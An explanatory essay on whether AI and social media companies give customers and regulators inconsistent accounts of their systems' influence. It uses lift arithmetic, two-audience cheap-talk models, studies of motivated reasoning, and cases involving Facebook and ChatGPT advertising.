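# How AI developers describe their systems' influence on users to customers, investors and regulators

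## What counts as an inconsistent account of influence

Customers and investors want to know that the advertising or AI systems a company sells work, which for many of these products means changing what people believe, buy or do. Regulators, legislators and courts care about the same effect because a system that changes behaviour may need limits. A company therefore gains when customers think its system is influential but stands to lose when regulators think so too, and the accounts it gives the two groups sometimes appear to conflict. Social media platforms have been accused of this inconsistency for years, and companies that sell ads in chatbots or offer chatbots for health now face the same accusation.

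An *efficacy claim* is a statement, usually to customers, that a system changes what its users believe, buy or do. An *influence denial* is a statement, usually to a regulator, legislator, court or the public, that a system has little or no such effect. OpenAI, which began selling ads in its chatbot ChatGPT in early 2026, has published two statements that resemble such a pair but don't contradict each other. Its sales page, *Advertise in ChatGPT*, offers advertisers a way to reach people as they "compare choices, and make decisions". Its notice for users, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, says, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The first statement is about what people decide, and the second is about what the chatbot writes.

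A fair comparison needs a *matched pair*, meaning two statements by one company to different audiences about the same system, effect, population and period. The effect must match in both the behaviour that changes and the measure of the change, so there are five things to check.

### The same-claim test

American law has a precedent for sorting such cases, though it concerns a person's statements rather than a company's. Carolyn Cleveland had a stroke in 1994, told the Social Security Administration that she was "unable to work", and received disability benefits. She also sued her former employer for disability discrimination, and to win she had to show that she could do the job with reasonable accommodation, such as extra time, if she needed it. The lower courts held that the benefits claim barred the lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Cleveland v. Policy Management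 Systems Corp* (1999). The benefits agency does not consider accommodation when it decides who is disabled, so a person can truthfully be unable to work under its rules and able to work under the discrimination statute. Her condition could also have changed between the two claims. But Cleveland still had to explain, well enough to satisfy a reasonable juror, how her statement to the agency was consistent with her lawsuit. The ruling did not change the law on plain factual contradictions, such as whether a traffic light was red or green.

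The same approach suits companies. Using different words with different audiences is not in itself inconsistent, but a company that does so should explain exactly what differs. How much room it has to explain a difference depends on the wording. "Our ads raised purchases by 20% in March" is a factual claim, much like a statement about the color of a traffic light, and leaves little room. "Our system does not manipulate users" leaves more, because "manipulate" is more like "disabled", a word whose meaning depends on the forum.

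The *system* is the easiest element to lose track of, because companies put several products under one name. A social media company can tell advertisers that its ads raise sales and tell a legislature that its ranking of friends' posts doesn't affect political opinions. The company mentions "the platform" in both statements, but it is describing two different pieces of software.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that one online retailer earned three times what it spent on ChatGPT ads over 28 days, and also states that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the first claim concerns users' behaviour and the second concerns the content of answers. An ad for garden fencing can increase sales without changing the answer above it. A statement that "ads do not influence our users" would conflict with the retailer's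 result, since that return depends on users doing something because of the ad.

Even within a single experiment, the estimated effect depends on the *population* measured. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) describes Facebook's own advertising tests, which compare everyone eligible to see an ad with a control group that could not see it. Some eligible people never see the ad, which lowers the average effect. An estimate for only the people who saw it would be higher.

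Two claims about influence can differ without being inconsistent if they cover different *periods*. Microsoft Advertising's *73% higher CTRs* (2025), a sales article about ads in the company's Copilot chatbot, reports that among shopping journeys that ended in a purchase, there were 53% more purchases within 30 minutes when Copilot was involved. According to a footnote, the data cover 21 to 31 December 2024. The sample consisted of users of Microsoft's Edge browser, and Microsoft inferred the purchases from web addresses. If the company later told a regulator that Copilot has a modest effect on shopping over a year, the December figure would not contradict that claim.

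The last element is the *measure*, where efficacy claims tend to be weakest as evidence of influence. According to the Microsoft article, Copilot users click on ads 73% more often than users of traditional search, and conversion rates (the share who go on to buy or sign up) are 16% higher. This compares two places to put an ad and includes no group that saw no ad, so it cannot show how many purchases the ads caused. OpenAI told advertisers in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* that a click "can be a meaningful signal" that an ad helped someone move forward. That may be true, but people also click on ads for things they had already decided to buy.

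### A worked example

Suppose that 1.0% of people buy a product when they have not seen an ad for it, and that 1.2% of otherwise similar people buy it when they have. Write p₀ for the share of buyers without the ad, p₁ for the share with it, and N for the number of viewers. Then:

- Lift = (p₁ − p₀) / p₀ = (1.2 − 1.0) / 1.0 = 20%
- Percentage-point rise = p₁ − p₀ = 0.2 points, or 2 extra buyers per 1,000 viewers
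- Extra buyers = N × (p₁ − p₀) = 10,000,000 × 0.002 = 20,000

*Lift* is the relative rise in an outcome caused by exposure, measured against a comparable group that was not exposed. The same arithmetic, in counts of purchases instead of shares, appears in Google's *Understand your Conversion Lift based on users measurement data*, a help page for advertisers. (Google calls the plain difference "absolute lift" and the ratio "relative lift"; "lift" alone means the ratio here.)

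A salesperson can call this campaign a strong result. Sales among viewers rose by a fifth, and if the campaign cost $100,000, each extra buyer cost $5. A lawyer for the same company can tell a regulator that the effect is small because, if the ad discouraged nobody from buying, 998 of every 1,000 viewers did what they would have done anyway. Both accounts are accurate and consistent with each other, because they describe the same effect in different units.

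The two descriptions can differ greatly, because the same percentage-point rise gives a much larger lift when few people would have bought without the ad. Google warns its customers that each extra purchase changes lift more when the control group buys little.

| Buy without the ad | Buy with the ad | Lift | Percentage-point rise | Extra buyers among 10 million viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 200% | 0.2 | 20,000 |
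| 1.0% | 1.2% | 20% | 0.2 | 20,000 |
| 10.0% | 10.2% | 2% | 0.2 | 20,000 |

The ad's effect in the example can also be inflated without an experiment. *Attribution* means crediting a purchase or other action to an ad because it followed the ad, which does not show that the ad caused it. A dashboard that credited the ad with every purchase among the 10 million viewers would report 120,000 sales at 83 cents each, six times the number the ad produced. Google also distinguishes for its advertisers between attributed conversions and incremental ones, which would not have happened without the campaign. A company that quotes attributed sales to customers and incremental sales to a regulator will appear to contradict itself.

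Accurate figures can still leave a false impression. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which readers of the BBC's news site saw one of two versions of a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some read that frequent mushroom eaters had a 50% lower chance of the condition, while others read the rates, about 9 in 100 compared with 19 in 100. Readers who saw only the 50% and had to guess the higher rate missed it by a median of 11 points. Readers who saw the rates had a median error of zero, but they had the easier task of remembering a number. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 94% of doctors judged a drug effective when they read its benefit as a relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68% when they read the same benefit in percentage points.

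*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (Brown and de Barra, 2023) describes "mismatched reporting", in which a communicator gives benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms. In the paper's example, a US task force reported that a bowel-cancer screening test cut the risk of death by 59% and perforated the bowel in about 1 of 1,000 to 10,000 examinations. A company does the same thing across two documents when it reports its influence to advertisers as relative lift and to legislators in percentage points. This is harder to notice because few people read both documents.

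A regulator needs the baseline, the percentage-point rise and the number of people exposed. A developer that denies influence by citing only the percentage-point rise leaves out the number exposed, which is needed to calculate how many people were affected. The seriousness of the effect also depends on the outcome. Twenty thousand extra sales of garden fencing would not concern a regulator, but 20,000 people stopping a medicine or changing their vote in a close election might.

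### Four readings of a conflicting pair

When two statements seem to clash, the claim to customers may be inflated, the denial may be false, both may be true but describe different quantities, or both may lack support. The worked example shows how two true statements can seem to conflict. Real cases illustrate the other three explanations, at least in part.

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on US campaigns and obtained data harvested from Facebook, is a likely example of a company that inflated its claims. It advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), examined the company's seized servers and told Parliament that this "may have been an exaggeration". The inventory it recovered for September 2015 included roughly 3,000 data points on 100 million people from one supplier, about 500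 on 160 million from others, and 570 Facebook "likes" for 30 million. The company mostly used standard techniques from freely available software, and its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the data it had used to build them. These findings undercut the sales pitch, but they don't settle how far the company's ads moved voters, because the ICO was investigating the handling of data and did not measure persuasion.

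Tobacco companies are the standard case of a false denial. *Harmful Marketing* (2025), a public health article, says the industry founded organisations to dispute research showing that smoking damages health and that cigarette companies were targeting children. It also says the industry ran a campaign that was supposedly meant to help parents keep their children from smoking, but was really used to reassure politicians that they need not regulate. In her final opinion in *United States v. Philip Morris*, which the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids quotes, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had "intentionally marketed to young people" under 21 to recruit "replacement smokers". Her finding about what the companies did and intended is strong evidence against a denial because it shows that they expected the marketing to work on the young, but it does not measure the marketing's actual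 effect.

The least dramatic reading is that neither statement has much evidence behind it, which may be common with new products. OpenAI acknowledges in its help page for advertisers, *Frequently asked questions*, that ChatGPT ads do not yet have performance benchmarks across advertisers, industries or campaign types. The threefold return in its August announcement came from a single retailer, and the company mentioned no control group, so the figure may include sales that would have happened anyway. OpenAI also says in the announcement that ads do not affect answers, but it describes no test of this. Both statements could be true, and OpenAI may have better evidence than it has published. Advertisers must have evidence for factual claims about their products before making them, but this evidence, called *substantiation*, need not be public. Outsiders cannot assess either statement from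 what the company has released.

A company can exaggerate its system's influence to one audience and minimise it to another. If the true lift is 20%, a company that advertises 60% and tells a regulator "no measurable effect" has done both. Comparing the two statements can show that they can't both be right, but someone has to measure the effect to find out whether one or both are wrong.

### What "motivated" adds

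A *motivated inconsistency* is a conflict between statements to different audiences in which each statement benefits the speaker with the audience that receives it. It need not be a deliberate lie. One pair of conflicting statements is not enough to show that an inconsistency is motivated, because large organisations often contradict themselves and some of those contradictions will benefit them by chance. Showing motivation requires a pattern across several pairs.

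A rough calculation shows how many pairs of statements are needed to tell a pattern from chance. If a company's discrepancies are random, as likely to hurt it as to help it, a single pair will favour the company half the time. Ten independent pairs will all favour it about once in a thousand times, and at least nine of the ten will do so about 1% of the time. This holds only if the person collecting the pairs chooses them without knowing which way they lean and decides beforehand what counts as favourable. Pairs reported in newspapers don't meet this condition, because journalists are unlikely to write about a company that undersold itself to advertisers. The pairs must also be independent, and ten statements based on the same paragraph from the legal department are closer to one observation than to ten.

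Even a clear pattern of inconsistency doesn't establish its cause, which could be deliberate deception, self-serving belief or poor coordination. Deliberate deception requires that someone knew the account was misleading, even if every statement in it was true. Brown and de Barra call misleading people with true statements "paltering", as when a seller, asked whether a car has had mechanical problems, replies that it drives very smoothly. In self-serving belief, the speaker is sincere. Sales staff come to believe the impressive figure and policy staff the reassuring one, and psychologists have studied how readily people believe what is in their interest to believe. Poor coordination requires neither bad faith nor bias. The advertising team works from a dashboard of clicks, the lawyers work from a policy document, and nobody reads both teams' statements before they go out.

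Poor coordination can produce errors that consistently favour the developer, even though one might expect them to go in both directions. Advertisers ask what they will gain and regulators ask what could go wrong, so two departments answering these different questions will produce a favourable pattern without anyone intending it. Economists have also modelled when a speaker benefits from telling two audiences different things, but an incentive to mislead is not evidence that anyone acted on it.

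Intent is hard to establish for one person, and Brown and de Barra argue that it is likely to be harder for a group. They point out that health communicators who report benefits and harms in mismatched units may be copying medical journals, which do the same. At Cambridge Analytica, the ICO found evidence that staff were sceptical of the company's data processing and worried by its leaders' public claims about its influence. Some staff therefore doubted the claims, but the leaders may have believed them. Whether the company was lying depends on whose beliefs count as the company's, and on who had shared their doubts with whom.

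## Why a company may tell customers and regulators different things

Customers and regulators know what a company gains by exaggerating or playing down its system's influence, so they have reason to discount claims the company would make whether or not they were true. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when listeners can still believe such a speaker. In game theory, *cheap talk* is a claim that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot verify. Experiments can test claims about influence, so such claims are not always cheap talk, but a regulator cannot run those experiments without the company's data.

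### The two-audience model

The model has one speaker, two audiences and two possible states of the world, and only the speaker knows which state is true. For an AI company, state 1 can stand for strong influence on users and state 2 for weak influence. Customers decide whether to buy the system, regulators decide whether to restrict it, and each audience does best by doing so only if the influence is strong. Neither audience cares what the other does, but the company cares about both decisions.

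Four numbers describe the company's interests. If influence is strong, v₁ is what the company gains when customers act on the truth instead of the opposite belief. If influence is weak, that gain is v₂. The corresponding numbers for regulators are w₁ and w₂. A negative number means the company would do better if that audience acted on the false belief.

When a company talks privately with customers, honesty is credible only if v₁ and v₂ are both at least zero. If either is negative, the company would rather lie in at least one state. Customers know this, so they ignore what it says. The same rule applies to regulators, with w₁ and w₂ in place of v₁ and v₂. When a single statement reaches both audiences, the company weighs both effects, and honesty is credible if v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ are both at least zero.

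Suppose that v₁ = 10, v₂ = −3, w₁ = −4 and w₂ = 5. If the company spoke only to customers, it would claim strong influence in either state, because admitting weak influence would leave it 3 worse off. If it spoke only to regulators, it would claim weak influence in either state, because admitting strong influence would leave it 4 worse off. Neither audience would learn anything from these separate statements. If the company has to make one statement to both, telling the truth gains it 10 − 4 = 6 when influence is strong and −3 + 5 = 2 when influence is weak, so it tells the truth and both audiences can believe it.

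Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*, where the speaker would not be honest with either audience in private but is honest in public. In *one-sided discipline*, the speaker would be honest in private with only one of the audiences, and that audience's presence keeps the public statement honest too. In *subversion*, the speaker would be honest in private with one audience but cannot be honest once the other is listening. The table gives invented payoffs for these cases and for the two in which speaking in private or in public makes no difference to honesty.

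| Case | Customers (v₁, v₂) | Regulators (w₁, w₂) | Public sums | Where honesty is credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 10, 4 | 3, 5 | 13, 9 | Everywhere |
| One-sided discipline | 10, 4 | −4, 5 | 6, 9 | With customers alone and in public |
| Subversion | 10, 4 | −15, 5 | −5, 9 | With customers alone |
| Mutual discipline | 10, −3 | −4, 5 | 6, 2 | In public only |
| No communication | 10, −10 | −8, 8 | 2, −2 | Nowhere |

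Because of subversion, more public disclosure doesn't always mean more information. In the table's example, the company would tell customers the truth in private, perhaps because customers who feel cheated leave. But it would lose 15 if a strong system were regulated, so it won't admit to strong influence where regulators can hear, and customers don't learn what they would have learned in private. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that talks to investors while a potential rival listens. The rival learns something from the firm's public statements if investors matter more to the firm, but investors learn nothing if keeping the rival out matters more.

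### When the stakes do not depend on the truth

The mutual-discipline example works because the company's payoffs depend on whether the system is actually influential. Convincing customers that it is influential was worth 10 to the company when this was true and only 3 when it was false. Suppose instead that a sale is worth b and regulation costs c in both states. Then v₁ = b, v₂ = −b, w₁ = −c and w₂ = c, so the public sums are b − c and c − b. Each sum is the negative of the other, so both can be at least zero only if b = c.

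A company that must address customers and regulators together can't contradict itself, but it may still be untruthful. If a sale is worth more than regulation costs, the company will claim strong influence to both, even when its influence is weak. If regulation costs more, it will claim weak influence to both, even when its influence is strong. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that a firm facing bond raters and a union may be a case of mutual discipline, since it wants to look rich to the raters and poor to the union. The same calculation shows that these opposing incentives are not enough to make the firm truthful. A good rating, relative to a wage rise, must also be worth more to a profitable firm than to an unprofitable one.

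In a richer model, a speaker can be partly honest. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) assumes that the truth can lie anywhere on a scale and that the speaker wants each audience's response to rise with it. Each audience is biased, in that it would choose a response somewhat above or below the one the speaker prefers. In public, a speaker who cares equally about both audiences behaves as if it faced a single listener whose bias is the average of the two. If the biases are equal and opposite, they cancel and the speaker can reveal the truth exactly. If they nearly cancel, the speaker can make credible but coarse statements, such as "high" or "low". Goltsman and Pavlov explain that speaking in public prevents the speaker from telling each listener a different lie. This model applies to an AI company only if the company wants regulators to be more cautious about its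 system when the system really is more influential.

### Adding a penalty for false statements

Farrell and Gibbons's model leaves out reputation and has no penalty for lying. The following extension, which is not in their paper, adds a penalty F for each false statement and keeps b and c fixed. When the company speaks to each audience privately, a false claim of strong influence wins a sale worth b, so F must be at least b to keep the company honest with customers. A false claim of weak influence avoids regulation that would cost c, so F must be at least c to keep it honest with regulators. When the company makes a single public statement, a false claim of strong influence also brings the regulation, and a false claim of weak influence also loses the sale. Lying then gains at most the difference between b and c, so F only has to be that large.

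With b = 10 and c = 8, it takes a penalty of at least 10 to keep the company honest with customers in private and at least 8 with regulators, but 2 is enough to keep a single public statement honest. A penalty of 5 would therefore deter a false public statement but leave both private lies profitable. These figures assume the company pays a penalty for every false statement. If it pays for only one in ten, the required penalties rise to 100, 80 and 20. Actual penalties also vary with the law that applies to each audience.

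A regulator could therefore achieve the effect of a much larger fine by requiring a company to give customers and regulators the same statement, provided that both read it. OpenAI's pages for advertisers and users are all public, but if no regulator reads a sales page, a company can tell customers something different there, just as it could in private.

### The advantage of saying little

Even when customers and regulators would believe an honest account, a company may prefer to tell neither anything useful. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each will stay as long as she thinks she has a fair chance but leave if she learns she has lost, so a boss who wants to keep both does best by revealing nothing.

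The same can happen with customers and regulators. Suppose customers buy unless they hear a reason not to, because they would rather risk buying a weak system than miss a strong one. Suppose also that regulators leave the company alone unless they hear a reason to act, because they worry more about imposing needless rules than about failing to impose necessary ones. With the mutual-discipline payoffs, the company gets 10 from silence and 6 from honesty when influence is strong, and 5 from silence and 2 from honesty when influence is weak.

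Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker in this position to avoid speaking in public, though it might make meaningless statements in private. Anyone comparing a company's documents would find this harder to spot than a contradiction. The company would write about "reaching people at key moments" on its sales page and "responsible design" in its regulatory submission, and neither document would contain a number that could conflict with the other.

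Some statements also cost money to make. Farrell and Gibbons point to American firms in the inflationary 1970s, many of which were slow to adopt an accounting method that would have lowered their reported profits and their tax bills, possibly because investors saw the same profit figure as the tax office and the firms wanted to impress them. These profit reports weren't cheap talk, because the tax depended directly on the reported number. The example suggests that an expensive statement to one audience can limit what a company tells another.

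### A laboratory test

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the model on 48 Princeton students. In each round, a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then sent the message "Heads" or "Tails" and could lie. Receivers chose between two actions whose payoffs depended on the coin. The students played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 rounds in threes, where one message went to both receivers. Roles and partners changed at random every round. Each three-person game combined two of the pair games, so the experimenters could see the effect of adding a second receiver.

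The table shows how often senders told the truth. A rate of 50% means that the message carried no information.

| Case | Truthful with each receiver alone | Truthful in public | Prediction in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% and 96% | 100% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% and 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% | 50% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% | 100% |
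| No communication | 72% and 63% | 56% | 50% |

The mutual-discipline result supports the theory most clearly, because senders who told either receiver alone almost nothing informative became almost entirely truthful when they faced both. In the subversion game, honesty fell as predicted, but only to 80%, so many students still told the truth when lying would have benefited them. Battaglini and Makarov made ten comparisons between a pair game and its three-person version, and the senders' behaviour matched the theory in all ten.

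Receivers matched it in eight. The clearest failure came in the one-sided discipline game, where the receiver whose interests conflicted with the sender's acted on the message only 17% of the time, although it was true 92% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these receivers focused on their own conflict with the sender and overlooked that the other receiver's presence gave the sender a reason to be truthful. That explains some distrust, but a receiver who ignored the message would have matched it about half the time, so most of them were doing the opposite of what it implied. Mistakes declined over the rounds, fastest in the most complicated games. A regulator might similarly dismiss an honest public statement because the company making it has an interest in avoiding rules.

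The pair games behind the mutual-discipline case come closest to a company talking to one audience, since the sender wanted the same action whatever the coin showed. Receivers acted on the message 81% and 85% of the time, although it was true only 43% and 63% of the time. In theory, they should have ignored it, and a company would gain little from a self-serving private claim because everyone would discount it. If real audiences are as trusting as these students, a company can gain from making such a claim.

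The students were playing for small sums, could see how the payoffs worked, and had no chance to build a reputation. Their behaviour is good evidence that people respond to these incentives when they understand them, but it can't show that any particular company has similar payoffs.

### How sincere people can produce two accounts

The explanations so far assume that the company knows the truth and decides what to say, but people can also come to believe whichever version suits them. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Their search for support is biased because they recall convenient facts and rules without noticing what they have passed over. Kunda thought that the same person might justify opposite conclusions on different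 occasions. If so, a manager could sincerely tell advertisers that the company's ads change behaviour and later, just as sincerely, tell a legislature that people mostly make up their own minds.

In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women who read that the risks were mild. This makes it less likely that heavy consumers simply started out with different beliefs about caffeine. Kunda conceded that many other studies of motivated reasoning had not ruled out that kind of explanation.

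Kunda also describes an experiment by Ginossar and Trope in which people judged how likely it was that a cab in a hit-and-run accident was green, using a witness's account and the proportion of cabs that were green. Most people ignore the proportion, but those asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer used it and gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. At a company, a person's role may similarly determine whether relative lift or a percentage-point rise seems more relevant, since both are legitimate calculations. Kunda cautions that the role-players may just have thought harder about the problem.

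Bargaining experiments show how far apart two sincere readings of the same evidence can be. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed a series of experiments based on a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Researchers gave each pair of participants the same 27 pages of evidence and made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, both guessed what a judge with the same pages had awarded, and they earned a reward for a close guess. Plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice defendants'. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

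That link did not prove that bias caused the disputes, so the researchers varied when people learned their role. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that some participants learned their role before reading the evidence, while others learned it only after they had read the evidence and made their guesses. People who knew their role from the start failed to settle more often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and got largely the same result. Knowing their role seems to affect how people read the evidence, and it has less effect once they have formed a view.

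Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, then tried to remove the bias in an experiment with 98 business students. In ordinary pairs, the plaintiff's guess of the judge's award exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783, or about 71% of the actual award of $30,560. In the other pairs, both students first listed the weaknesses in their own case, and the average gap was $4,676. Without the list, 35% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 4% with it. In earlier research, warning people about the bias had not worked, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

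A company's sales and policy teams are much like plaintiffs and defendants who know their role before they read the case file, so each could honestly reach a different estimate of influence from the same data. Professional experience may not prevent this. Stark and Milyavsky, who randomly assigned 468 law students to represent one side of a simulated injury case, note earlier findings that practising lawyers also tend to judge in favour of the side they represent. However, the gap between the two sides in a classroom negotiation is weak evidence of how large the gap would be in a company, and teams that never see each other's data could disagree just as much without any bias.

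Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, uses a mathematical model to show when colleagues will reinforce each other's denial of bad news. People working on a shared project receive bad news about it, and each can either face the news or put it out of mind. Denial lets them go on enjoying the prospect of success, but it also leads them to put more effort into a bad project. The news is easier to accept if colleagues' misplaced effort still does you some good. But if their effort deepens your losses, the truth is harder to face and you are more tempted to join them in denial, which Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion".

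For some strengths of this taste for hopeful thinking, realism and denial can each sustain themselves in the same organisation if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

Here q is the chance of good news, θH and θL are the project's expected value after good and bad news, and 1 − α is the share of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues. If q is 0.9, θH is 10 and θL is −5, the left side is 1.5. If half of each person's payoff depends on colleagues, the right side is 2.5 and the group could settle into either pattern. If only a fifth depends on them, the right side is 1 and the condition fails.

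Bénabou finds that in a hierarchy employees tend to adopt their leaders' realism or denial, because leaders' mistakes harm employees more than employees' mistakes harm leaders. The organisations most at risk of collective denial work on new and complex products that usually make money but could end in disaster, and their members can't easily leave or sell their stake. That description would fit a young AI company that pays its staff partly in shares they cannot yet sell. Still, the model explains shared denial better than it explains contradictory claims, because a company in collective denial about its system's influence on users would tell customers and regulators the same wrong thing. For the claims to conflict, the sales and policy teams would have to hold different false beliefs.

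### What would tell the explanations apart

Readers can rarely tell from statements alone whether a company is lying or sincerely believes what suits it, even if its claims change when the stakes do. Bénabou cites an experiment by Mayraz in which people were assigned to buy or sell at a price and then predicted it. Their predictions leaned towards what would profit them, although they were paid for accuracy. So if a company became more reassuring as soon as a legislature proposed a new rule, random confusion would be a less likely explanation, but it would still be unclear whether anyone had lied. Researchers have also looked for this pattern in oil companies' documents.

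Decisions that staff make with their own money, or with the company's, are better evidence of what they believe. Bénabou describes research by Cheng and colleagues on managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. These managers were more likely than lawyers and analysts outside the business to buy a house at the peak of the market, and slower to sell as prices fell. They probably would not have done this if they had known that a crash was coming. An AI company's internal plans can provide similar evidence. If the company advertises a 20% lift and uses that figure to set budgets, its managers probably believe it, but if they plan on 2%, someone at the company knew that the advertised figure was too high.

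It also matters who saw the evidence. If one executive approved both the sales claim and the regulatory submission after seeing the same experimental results, the division of work between teams doesn't explain the conflict. If the policy team never received the results, its denial may be careless rather than dishonest, unless someone deliberately withheld them.

Under the two-audience model, a company that tailors its claims should change its sales page once it learns that a regulator is reading it, even if the evidence has stayed the same. A team that believes its figure has more reason to defend it or publish the data. But a changed page is weaker evidence of tailoring than it seems, because a cautious lawyer might also remove an accurate claim.

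A company could test whether biased reading of the evidence explains why its sales and policy teams describe a system's influence differently. Kunda reports experiments by Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgments were less biased, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. If they had just been adjusting their answers to please an audience, learning it afterwards should have worked too. So before either team writes its account, the company could ask sales staff to list reasons why the influence might be small and policy staff to list reasons why it might be large. Babcock and colleagues' results suggest that if biased reading caused the disagreement, the two teams' estimates should then move closer together. If the teams privately reach the same estimate and the published accounts still conflict, biased reading is no longer a good explanation.

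## Public statements compared: social media, chatbot advertising and health chatbots

Public statements are the easiest evidence to collect, and most accusations of inconsistency start from them. The best-known accusation concerns Facebook (now Meta), which spent years telling political campaigns that its ads could win votes. But after the 2016 US presidential election, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, dismissed a question about the site's influence on the result as "crazy".

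### Facebook and elections, 2016 to 2018

Facebook made its claims to campaigns in "success stories" published to attract advertisers. The Intercept's *Facebook Quietly Hid Webpages Bragging of Ability to Influence Elections* (2018) quotes two from a section on government and politics. In one, Facebook wrote that Florida governor Rick Scott had used its ads to raise Hispanic turnout in his successful re-election bid, "resulting in a 22% increase in Hispanic support". In the other, it described its work with the Scottish National Party, which won 56 of Scotland's 59 seats in the 2015 UK election, as "triggering a landslide". Facebook also featured Pat Toomey's 2016 Senate campaign in Pennsylvania.

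Zuckerberg was asked about fabricated news stories at a technology conference two days after the 2016 election. He replied that they were a very small part of the content on Facebook, and that it was a "pretty crazy idea" that they had influenced the election in any way. The Intercept treats this as a denial that the site had any such power, and calls it disingenuous.

Under the same-claim test, the statements differ in system, population and period. Zuckerberg was talking about fabricated stories that users share with each other, while the success stories describe ads that a campaign pays to show to chosen voters, in different electorates and different years. Someone could consistently believe that well-aimed ads win votes and that hoaxes mostly reach people who have already made up their minds. But Zuckerberg's phrase "in any way" allowed almost no exceptions, and his denial had little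 support at the time, whether or not it was true, because nobody could have studied the question yet.

The claim about Scott had little support either. Facebook didn't make clear in that sentence whether it meant a relative rise of 22% or a rise of 22 percentage points. If Scott's Hispanic support started at 40%, the first would take it to about 49% and the second to 62%. Facebook also credited its ads with a change that could have come from television, canvassing or a weaker opponent. In Scotland, the 2014 independence referendum had transformed party loyalties before the landslide.

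In a Facebook post in September 2017, Zuckerberg wrote that calling the idea crazy had been dismissive and that he regretted it. He added that Facebook had played a far bigger role in the election by giving people a voice, letting candidates communicate directly with voters and helping millions of people to vote. The post partly reconciles his remark with the success stories, because it separates fabricated news from what campaigns do on the platform. He was also publicly claiming influence for Facebook, but only the kinds that reflect well on the company.

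The Intercept had a screenshot from June 2017 that showed a politics section in Facebook's menu of success stories. By March 2018, Facebook had removed the section, though the Scott and SNP pages remained online for anyone who had the address. These dates don't show whether Facebook removed the section before or after it testified to Congress in the autumn of 2017. A spokesperson said Facebook had archived a number of the studies, but did not answer when asked why the whole section had gone. The removal could be a sign of tailoring or only of legal caution.

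At those hearings, Facebook, Google and Twitter answered questions about Russian accounts that had posed as Americans. CJR's *Tech platforms would like to have their cake and eat it too* (2017) argues that the companies stressed how little of the activity on their platforms was involved (0.004%, according to Facebook) while telling advertisers how effective those platforms were. Facebook also admitted that almost 150 million users had been exposed to the Russian material, after first saying there was no evidence of Russian involvement and later putting the number at a few million.

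A tiny share of content can still reach a huge audience. A share of 0.004% is 1 item in 25,000, and someone who scrolls past 200 items a day sees 73,000 in a year. If the Russian posts had been spread evenly, that person would have seen about three of them that year. Facebook's percentage may well have been accurate, but legislators could learn little from it about how many people the posts had reached.

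Neither figure measures influence. More than one senator argued that the platforms' best advertisement was how much influence the Russians had bought for about $100,000. But that money paid for ads, while most of the 150 million saw unpaid posts, and exposure doesn't show that anyone voted differently. The senators were using the companies' own sales pitch as evidence of danger, so if the companies exaggerated their influence, the senators exaggerated the danger too.

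### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's defence against a charge of inconsistency is that its statements to users are about ChatGPT's answers, while its statements to advertisers are about purchases. How well this works depends on what the company has promised, and its executives' promises differ slightly. In January 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, wrote that "ads will not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" (quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, 2026). The chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer", according to Complex's *OpenAI Plans ChatGPT Ads, Premium Users Won’t Be Affected*.

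Altman promised that OpenAI would not accept payment for ChatGPT's answers, whereas Simo promised that advertising would not influence them. There is no evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to steer conversations towards shopping so that it can show more ads. If it did, Simo's promise would be false, but Altman's would still be true because no advertiser would have paid for an answer. A regulator who wants to hold the company to its word should therefore use Simo's version, which OpenAI repeated in its February notice to users.

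The defence holds if taken literally, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because an answer can make the ad below it more effective. OpenAI tells users that it chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, their past chats and their past interactions with ads. If ChatGPT explains that a cedar panel is a good way to screen a garden, and an ad for cedar panels appears underneath, the advice may make the ad work better. Users who trust that the advice is independent may be especially receptive. OpenAI's promise to users could therefore increase the value of its ads, and its page for advertisers lists "Built with user trust in mind" as a selling point.

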